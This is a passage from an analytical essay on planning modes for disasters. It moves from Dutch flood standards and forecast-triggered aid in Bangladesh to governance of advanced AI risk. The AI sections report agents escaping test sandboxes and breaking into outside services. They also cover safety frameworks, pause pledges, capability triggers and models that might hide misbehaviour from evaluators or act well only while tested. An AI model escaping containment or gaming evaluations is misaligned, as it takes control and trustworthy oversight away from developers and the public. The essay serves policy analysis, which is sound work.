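If the sea rises 0.5 centimetres a year, the trigger is 42.5 centimetres, but it drops to 27.5 centimetres if the rate is 1.5 centimetres a year. Planners therefore have to track the speed of the rise as well as the level, which is difficult because wind and tides can hide an acceleration for years.

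Pathways let a government avoid relying on a single forecast, but keeping options open can cost money. If a dike may need to be wider in 2070, the land beside it has to stay empty now, even if a developer would pay well for it. A government can also use "wait for the trigger" as an excuse to put off expensive work. The method still depends on prediction, because engineers need models to estimate when a barrier will fail.

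The earlier modes all remain in use. Since 2017 Dutch law has set a permitted chance of flooding for each stretch of dike, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year for nearly all of them, and the dikes must meet these standards by 2050. The 21 remaining water boards still inspect the dikes and raise their own taxes, and volunteers still patrol when the water is high. If a dike broke, the mayor would still need emergency powers, as in 1953.

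### Money that moves on a forecast

The Dutch added one mode to another over centuries. Humanitarian agencies have recently tried to combine modes deliberately. Aid usually starts after a disaster, when agencies assess the damage and appeal for money. When severe floods hit Bangladesh in 2019, cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached households about 100 days after the floods peaked.

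Forecast-based aid relies on frameworks in which agencies agree beforehand on a trigger, a list of actions and a sum of money. The fund releases the money once a forecast reaches the trigger. CERF (2025) reserves these frameworks for shocks that occur about once every three to five years. The decision to release the money belongs to prediction, the plan belongs to anticipation, and the money held ready resembles the reserves of expectation. The agencies then work as quickly as they would in an emergency. Before Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the framework for Cuba went into action within four minutes of the forecast reaching the trigger, five days before the storm arrived.

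*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied how early cash affected families along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. The first trigger came on 4 July, when forecasters saw a more than 50 percent chance that in about ten days the river would exceed a flow it reaches once in five years. The World Food Programme (WFP) began phoning families to check their details. On 11 July a five-day forecast put the river at least 85 centimetres above the official danger level, and the fund released the money. WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to 23,434 households by mobile phone. It paid more than half of them on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main gauge.

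Bangladesh had 16 mobile payment companies, but WFP had time to sign a contract with only one, bKash. Families on WFP's lists without a working bKash account received nothing, and the study used them as its comparison group instead of assigning families at random. About ten to twelve weeks later, interviewers telephoned 6,803 households on the payment list and 2,235 in the comparison group.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Households sent cash |
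|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

Most of these effects are modest, which is plausible because the money covered two weeks' food and the flood lasted more than a month. The effect on going without food is much larger but less certain. It comes from a smaller survey, which asked about 1,400 households to recall the flood five months later. The estimated reduction has also changed between versions of the study, from 36 percent in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) to 52 percent in a summary by CSAE, an Oxford research centre, and 62 percent in 2026. The direction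 is the same each time, but the exact figure is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

The comparison group arose by accident, and the two groups were similar in household size, housing and phone use. But those sent cash were slightly better educated, and the study had no data on income or wealth before the flood. People who keep a payment account working may also be better organised in other ways. More importantly for the typology, the study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that the same money would have helped less a week after the flood. The payment may also have helped partly because families took it as a warning.

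The approach has grown quickly. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), agencies acted on forecasts 146 times across 54 countries in 2025 and released almost $120 million, or about $12.50 per person reached. The number of active frameworks rose from 154 to 262. Bangladesh alone has 24 frameworks for eight hazards, with $37.5 million in funding agreed in advance, according to UN Bangladesh's *Bangladesh Humanitarian Bulletin Issue #2* (2026).

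But CERF expected to receive only about $410 million in 2025, its lowest income in a decade, and had promised $124.7 million to 25 frameworks. If each framework paid out once every three to five years, the average cost would be $25 million to $42 million a year. CERF had paid out about $38 million by mid-November. It can afford the average, but it also has to be ready for a year in which many frameworks are triggered at once.

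### Paying for floods that do not come

If agencies release money whenever the forecast probability of a flood reaches 75 percent, about one payment in four will be for a flood that doesn't happen, even if the forecast is perfectly reliable. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, argue that these false alarms are inherent in a working system. If an evacuation takes three days and forecasters are confident only two days ahead, the agencies have to evacuate people faster, accept more false alarms or get better forecasts.

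The cost of a false alarm depends on the action. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a measure costs $50 per household and saves $100 if the flood comes. If it is worthless in a dry year, it pays only when the chance of a flood, p, is above 50 percent. But poor families can spend cash whether or not it floods. If the payment is still worth $40 to them in a dry year, acting pays when

100p + 40(1 − p) > 50

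which is true above about 17 percent. A cash programme can therefore use a much lower trigger than an evacuation.

Repeated false alarms can also reduce people's trust in warnings. In a simulation in *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a severe flood does more damage after several false alarms in a row because people trust the warning less, even though forecasters predict the flood correctly. This loss of trust is an assumption of the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real people behave this way. But some of the 34 practitioners whom Thompson and Gibbins surveyed or interviewed described the same problem. For flash floods in Bangladesh in 2026, WFP added rainfall forecasts to its river-level trigger to reduce this risk.

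A worse problem is a forecast whose stated probabilities are wrong, because agencies may take decades to find out. A framework that pays out every four years will do so five times in 20 years. If the forecast gives a 75 percent chance of flooding each time, and floods follow three of the five payouts, the agency still can't tell whether the true chance is 75 percent or 50 percent. Exactly three floods would have a 26 percent chance of occurring in the first case and a 31 percent chance in the second.

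### Why disasters are not enough

The flood of 1953 supplied money and political authority for the Dutch shift to calculated standards, but it probably changed the mode only because officials already knew Wemelsfelder's method. The same storm killed 307 people in England, where a committee under Lord Waverley recommended in 1954 that defences for the most valuable areas should withstand a repeat of that flood. This was essentially the old Dutch rule of building to the highest flood seen. The Netherlands also had far more to lose than England. The Dutch response to an earlier flood, in 1916, also suggests that a method had to be available. Parliament approved a dam across the Zuiderzee, a large inland sea, but nobody yet had a way to turn flood frequencies into a national standard.

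The later shift to anticipation had different causes. In the Netherlands, the main one was that engineers could no longer treat past tides as a guide to future ones, though high rivers had also alarmed the country in 1995. In Bangladesh, good river forecasts and mobile payments made early aid possible, and the late response of 2019 showed why it was needed. Committing the money beforehand also removed a political obstacle, since voters tend to reward politicians more for relief than for preparation.

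Keeping a new mode going requires a body with a continuing duty and a reliable income. Dutch water boards have both, whereas CERF depends on what governments choose to give each year. A society can also move backwards, as Qing China did from expectation to emergency when officials let the granaries run down.

Two cases are too few to show how common these patterns are. Both concern floods, which return often enough for engineers to keep records and for officials to learn from mistakes, and both are well known partly because they went fairly well. In the Dutch case, the disaster, the new statistics and rapid economic growth came so close together that nobody can measure their separate effects. Comparing it with England helps only a little because the two coasts are so different. A better test would start with a list of disasters, including many that changed nothing, and check whether a workable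 method and someone to pay for it were in place before each one. Even that test would provide little evidence about dangers that have never struck.

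## Which modes organise planning for advanced AI today?

No AI system has caused a disaster close to the size of the 1953 flood, so planners have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, only a growing number of smaller incidents. In July 2026 a group of AI agents, programs that use other software to carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), into four other services.

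The governments, companies and forecasters who plan for the dangers of advanced AI do not classify their arrangements by the four modes, so the classification here is an interpretation. It sorts the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026, first by whether time was short, then by whether they depended on a forecast, and then by whether people acted on a sign or only kept watch.

### Alarms, deadlines and pauses

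China has added AI to the system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on a list of dangers that call for mass monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance that applies these phases to companies offering generative AI and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

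Most of this emergency framework is anticipation, since only the third phase, response and rescue, deals with harm already under way. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require AI developers to adopt safety policies for the first two phases, and say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. For the third phase, they suggest briefly that a company could cut off access to a dangerous model and that the owners of data centres could deny it hardware. Google did something similar in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after a fault. But an image generator is easy to switch off because it does not copy itself to other computers.

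Other governments have focused on how quickly developers must report incidents. A Californian law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act, gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

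A company cannot report an incident before it knows its own model is involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The next day the Chinese government announced a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, but neither quotation defines an incident. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)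 still described the channel as proposed. Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

OpenAI's pauses are closer to the emergency mode than any of these plans are. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code. It paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned runs for longer. In September another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days.

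The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI tested its defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that three weeks later the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

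A company can gain time by stopping a training run that worries it, whereas a mudflow keeps moving while officials argue. OpenAI needed no exceptional powers to do this, since it was suspending its own work. The return to normal is less reassuring, because OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has paused work twice, for different reasons. At the end of August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pretraining, the initial stage of building its next model, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over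 safety concerns*, he said no specific incident had prompted the delay. This second pause belongs under anticipation because Anthropic was not short of time.

### Preparing and promising

AI developers often say that far more powerful systems are coming. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path".

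People who hold such an expectation may prepare for what is coming or merely announce it. One way to tell is to check what the speaker's organisation has already done at its own expense. VOA's account of Wang's essay mentions no commitment by Meta. There is more evidence of preparation behind Amodei's two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and its sequel in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), security and related work, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues.

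In the November essay, Amodei also promises that AI will bring great benefits and writes that stopping its development would be undesirable. Such claims help to attract investors, and Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before the essay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of what caused the rise, but the delay does not seem to have reduced investors' confidence in the company.

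In its August statement, OpenAI makes a more worrying promise. It expects AI models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models, so that safeguards will improve as fast as the dangers. This resembles a climate plan that relies on carbon-removal machines nobody has yet built at the necessary scale. OpenAI has more evidence for its promise, since its agents found real flaws in September, but finding flaws in a sandbox is only part of defending it.

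Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, use Koselleck's ideas to examine such promises. They read 31 texts by prominent commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and looked for claims that went beyond what anyone had experienced. In one, Bill Gates wrote that once developers could generalise a learning algorithm, they would have a machine able to do everything a human brain can. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues point out that models like ChatGPT did not even keep learning from their conversations. Their method helps separate expectation from experience, but the boundary has moved since 2023. For example, people now have experience of models that find unknown software flaws without help.

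*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that rival accounts of AI all present its course as predetermined and so narrow governments' choices. It examines one text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress, and critics of present harms. This evidence only partly supports the claim. Those who fear extinction call for an international halt or strict limits, which makes sense only if governments can change the outcome. They sound more like Dupuy's prophet, who announces a catastrophe in the hope of preventing it. The critics' text also says that people can refuse harmful systems altogether.

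The reserves that normally go with expectation are largely missing from these statements. The nearest equivalent to a granary is Anthropic's reassigned staff, but they are working on its present models rather than being held in reserve.

### How a threshold becomes a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a form of anticipation because the developer decides in advance how to respond to capabilities that its models may not yet have. Its basic form is a rule that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Zhang and colleagues credit the writer Holden Karnofsky with the term "if-then commitment" for this kind of rule. People can agree to it even if they disagree about how soon a model will be able to do X. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one.

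A developer starts with a type of harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold by describing a capability that would make that harm much easier to cause. It then tests models for that capability during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards it has named, such as filters for dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer is supposed to hold the model back. A developer may also act when its tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security around Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had passed a threshold.

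OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI warned in August that a model might reach this level, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to do so.

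A Critical rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release, and to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But engineers can specify a safeguard well before anyone has shown that it works. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since added stronger checks. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The company also says it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

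Models rated Critical still reach the market, and the threshold mainly controls who can use their cyber capabilities. By late October OpenAI was offering GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates Critical, to paying subscribers with the protections it had built for Astra. Developers paid half as much for it as for the previous version. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model made for finding and exploiting flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. If that claim is true, the rating is well founded.

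OpenAI also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and can change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching the framework's limits. Changing a limit just before it is reached invites suspicion, but OpenAI had a reasonable motive. The old framework had no cyber threshold above Critical, so it had no further requirements for a stronger model.

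Outside pressure on companies to follow a framework is growing but uneven. California requires large developers to publish one and follow it, and New York soon will too, but companies still decide much of what their frameworks contain. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so, including all three of the Chinese companies they name.

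### A pledge withdrawn

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's pledge to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. If one developer stops and its rivals continue, it falls behind, and they may still build a dangerous model. METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually because there is no fixed threshold for stopping.

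Both sides have a point. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives people false comfort, so withdrawing it openly is at least honest. But competition was already strong when Anthropic made its pledge, and a pledge to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks anyway. Amodei called this "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But a voluntary delay is a weaker form of anticipation than a trigger, because nobody outside the company could have known when to expect it or complained if it had not happened.

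Amodei now proposes a legal trigger, with governments blocking the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A national law could solve the collective action problem among American companies, but they would still worry about Chinese ones.

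OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal a few hours after Amodei's. According to InfoCom's Greek account, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that actually came next, then

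perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each of those words a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure doesn't depend on anyone inventing harder exams, but it has serious defects as a trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

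### Forecasts two decades apart

METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators examined OpenAI's systems, also produces one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. If a task takes a person time t, they describe the model's chance of success with a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

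where b measures how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put h at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, two models released in the same year.

By May, METR could say only that the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The researchers need tasks that the model often fails, and they have too few that are long enough. The test therefore no longer gives a usable number for the newest models, which are the ones planners most want to measure.

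Forecasters can still extend the trend, but the result depends heavily on how much of it they use. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a model would reach a working month of about 167 hours after

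log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

That takes about 10 months at METR's faster rate, 14 at the AI Futures rate and 22 at the slower one, so the dates range from January 2027 to January 2028. These dates are a simple extrapolation from a lower bound, not a forecast by either group.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 persuasion tournament, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and obtained much later dates. It asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply a roughly 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) that it arrives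 by 2050.

Much of the gap of more than 20 years arises because the forecasts answer different questions. A model that completes half of a set of month-long software tasks could still do legal work worse than a good lawyer. But the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so there is some reason to doubt the later dates too.

Developers' decisions also affect the forecasts. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. If this continues, doubling times will shorten. Requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next would tend to lengthen them.

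Few of the known plans depend on any of these dates. OpenAI would have rated Astra Critical whether the experts' median was 2030 or 2050, and Anthropic has not tied its delay to a forecast. The EU's code of practice, however, gives forecasts a formal role. A company that follows it has to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when its own models might pass it, so that the authorities can prepare. If the company defined that level as the ability to complete month-long tasks, it could defend either of two dates a year apart, depending on which of METR's two trends it extended.

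## How could the typology improve planning for advanced AI risk?

Governments must make decisions about AI before forecasters agree on a date, and the four modes offer one way to choose what to do. But nobody seems to have published a study that applies them to AI, so using them this way means extrapolating from floods, famines and pandemics.

Chateauraynaud himself has come closest to applying the typology to advanced AI. *Chimères nanobiotechnologiques et post-humanité* (Chateauraynaud, Doury and colleagues, 2012) examined promises and prophecies about nanotechnology in much the same vocabulary as the Namur slides. In his 2021 list of four futures, Chateauraynaud put "digital artefacts" under technological breakthrough, together with nuclear fusion and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. He assigned this group to foresight, promise and science fiction,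 and to none of the typology's four modes. Those categories describe fairly well how people sell a technology, but someone planning for its dangers needs the modes he placed elsewhere, including anticipation, which he linked to local alternatives such as shared gardens.

### Five questions about one danger

"AI risk" covers too many different things for one plan. A planner can take a single danger and ask five questions about it.

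| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Have similar events happened often enough to count? | Estimate the odds and plan on them (prediction) | Work from scenarios and early signs (anticipation) |
| Will a usable warning come first? | Agree on a trigger and an action (anticipation) | Restrict the activity beforehand (precaution) and keep reserves (expectation) |
| Is the lead time longer than the response takes? | Carry out the plan when the warning comes | Start earlier, work faster, or face an emergency |
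| Can people undo the harm? | Allow trials and learn from mistakes | Ask for more proof of safety before anyone proceeds |
| Does somebody have the means and the right to act? | Give them a duty and a budget | Create such a body before relying on any plan |

The answers will often point to several modes at once and show which mode each part of a plan should rely on. People tend to skip the question of who can act. Britain's Exercise Alice identified sensible steps against a coronavirus four years before Covid, but nobody was responsible for taking them.

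### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

The answers differ greatly between two kinds of AI danger, which the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls decisive and accumulative in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive catastrophe is existential and happens in one abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. The machine would have reason to kill people because they might switch it off and because it could use the atoms in their bodies.

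In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040, when AI runs much of daily life and society has several problems, none of which would be enough to cause a collapse alone. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everybody, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people no longer trust anyone enough to organise a common response, so regional conflicts grow into wars.

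The story is a thought experiment without probabilities. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative kind less likely than the decisive kind, but that isn't evidence that they are equally likely. She calls for computer simulations to investigate further. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, she replies that today's societies are far more closely connected, as Covid showed. This explains how a collapse could spread around the world, but it doesn't establish that the survivors could never rebuild.

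Even so, the distinction is useful for planning. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI needs to include more ways for a catastrophe to happen. The five questions lead to a similar conclusion about plans.

In a sudden loss of control, an AI system escapes from its developer and nobody can stop it. This has no close precedent. The July attack on Hugging Face gives some experience of agents that leave a test environment, but it is little guide to a system that can keep people from switching it off. Tests of what models can do may give warning months ahead, but perhaps not on the day itself. Once the system has copied itself to other computers, the lead time could be hours, and by assumption nobody can undo the harm. The developer and the owner of the data centre are best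 placed to act, provided they notice.

Most of the work therefore has to happen before an escape, through limits on what a model can access and preset conditions for stopping its development. Emergency plans are still useful for smaller escapes, which are probably more common and which people can stop.

Suppose a government lets AI systems decide benefit claims, then check those decisions, and finally draft the rules, while banks, courts and newspapers do much the same. This is a gradual loss of human influence, and unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario it need not end with a shock. Partial precedents include the "flash crashes" that automated trading has caused and the Japanese towns whose decline no one could date to a particular day. There are many signs of the change, but none that requires an official to act this week. Reversing it is easy at first and becomes harder as experienced staff retire.

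Emergency measures are of little use here because there is no deadline. Expectation may be more useful. A benefits office could keep enough staff trained to work without AI and test them for a day each year, much as a town keeps a lookout. Assigning responsibility is harder because hundreds of organisations make these decisions and none is responsible for their combined effect. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of local and regional oversight bodies, similar to environmental protection agencies. For decisive risks, she suggests central control, with treaties like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

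### Where to set the trigger

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Dutch planners have to allow for this when they decide how much sea-level rise should trigger work on a new barrier. The sea rises by a few millimetres each year, whereas measures of AI capability have been doubling, so an AI trigger must be set much further below the dangerous level than people would intuitively expect.

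Suppose that capability doubles every d months, that it becomes dangerous at level C, and that a response takes L months to prepare. L months before the danger begins, capability stands at

C × 2^(−L/d)

This is the highest trigger that still leaves enough time. If the response takes a year, the trigger as a share of the dangerous level is

2^(−12/4) = 1/8 for a doubling time of four months

2^(−12/7) ≈ 0.30 for a doubling time of seven months

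The trigger depends only on the ratio of response time (L) to doubling time (d). If the doubling time is four months, a developer that cuts its response time from 12 months to six can raise the trigger from 12.5 percent to about 35 percent. Keeping the 12-month response time but lengthening the doubling time to eight months would have the same effect.

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of what this means. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a response that takes a year has to be triggered at about 21 hours. Starting from METR's figure of at least 16 hours in March 2026, a model would have reached that trigger in about May. If the doubling time is seven months, the trigger is about 51 hours, which the same model would reach in early 2027.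 Both triggers are above the range that METR can measure reliably, so METR could not currently confirm that a model had passed either.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time is steady and that the response starts immediately, but neither assumption is safe. If a developer tests its models only every three months, a model may pass the trigger just after a test, so the trigger has to be lowered to about 7 percent to allow for 15 months. If AI speeds up AI research and the doubling time drops from four months to three after the response begins, a trigger at one-eighth gives only nine months, and the response would be ready three months too late.

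It is more worrying that nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and that measured capability may be a poor guide to it. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. A model that manages each step half the time completes the attack with a probability of

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

At 90 percent per step, the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The score on individual steps has less than doubled, but the attack has become more than 300 times as likely to succeed. Danger can also lag behind capability, for instance when defenders use the same models to repair their software. Testers may miss some of what a model can do, and capability tests don't directly measure how a model will tend to behave when nobody is watching.

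A low trigger also causes more false alarms. At one-eighth of the dangerous level, models will still look harmless, and a company that stops work will lose money to competitors that carry on. Splitting the response reduces this cost. If six months of cheap preparation, such as design work and drafting rules, must come before six months of expensive building, only the preparation has to start at one-eighth, and the building can wait until 35 percent of the dangerous level.

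For the gradual danger, capability is probably the wrong thing to measure. An old model that every ministry depends on may reduce human influence more than a new one that few people use. The benefits office could instead count the staff who can do the work without AI. Say it needs 60 percent of its original number to manage alone, loses 10 percent of those remaining each year, and takes two years to train replacements. It has to start training when the share falls to

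0.6 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 0.74

At that rate it will reach this trigger in just under three years. The number is invented, but an office could measure its own without a forecast of AI progress.

### If no warning comes

All these triggers depend on signs that people can see in time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be too late, particularly if capabilities jump suddenly.

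A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let c be the cost of a safeguard that prevents harm D, and p the chance that the harm will happen if nobody acts. If the danger is real, a planner who waits gets a usable warning with probability w and can then buy the same protection at the same price. Acting now costs c, and waiting costs on average

p × [wc + (1 − w)D]

With c = 1, D = 100 and p = 5 percent, waiting is the better choice only if w, the chance of a usable warning, is above about 81 percent. If p is 2 percent, the threshold drops to about 51 percent.

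Forecasters argue mostly about p, and earlier tournaments suggest they will continue to. They may find it easier to learn about w. A company could secretly train a model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether its own evaluators detect it. If the evaluators miss half of such models, officials should not rely on a plan that waits for them to raise the alarm. Success would be less conclusive, because a more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

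The possibility that warnings may not come is a good objection to plans that consist only of triggers, but a weaker one to the typology, which includes other responses for that case. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions both early-warning systems and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Such rules are closer to precaution and don't require anyone to spot the danger in time, although someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

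### Who gets to declare an emergency?

The model has a weakness that matters politically. If D is large enough, almost any measure seems worth its cost. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise an influential approach to existential risk partly for this reason. They call it "techno-utopian" because it places enormous value on a technologically advanced future with vast numbers of happy people. One low estimate they cite is 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, a measure that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save

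10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10 million

lives on average. Someone who accepts this sum could justify a great deal of coercion today. Cremer and Kemp warn that such assumptions are open to misuse and to "securitisation", which means treating an issue as a security threat so urgent that the usual political limits no longer apply.

They also argue that few people share the moral views behind the approach. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. These figures are evidence that the approach is unrepresentative, but not that its supporters would abuse emergency powers. The unlawful declarations of emergency that Bjørnskov and his colleagues counted support the fear of abuse more directly.

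Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and gradual catastrophes strengthens this objection. The central authority she proposes to guard against a sudden catastrophe would need to act fast, and would probably need to monitor who was using large amounts of computing power. But surveillance and the loss of public trust are among the disruptions that build up to a gradual catastrophe. A measure against a sudden catastrophe could therefore make a gradual one more likely, and a planner who asked the five questions only about sudden loss of control would miss this.

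Narrow powers avoid much of the problem. A law could allow an official to order a data centre to disconnect a particular model for 72 hours, and a court would have to approve any extension. That would be enough to handle many escapes without suspending anyone's rights to speak, vote or travel.

Cremer and Kemp favour deliberation by ordinary citizens. Citizens could not consult one another during an attack that lasts three days, but they could help to decide beforehand what counts as an emergency and what officials may do in one. They could also discuss what counts as irreversible harm. Bostrom's original definition of existential risk would count it as a catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. A permanent ban on advanced AI might then count as one too. Many people would disagree, and technical testing could not show that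 they were wrong.

### Forecasts and political choice

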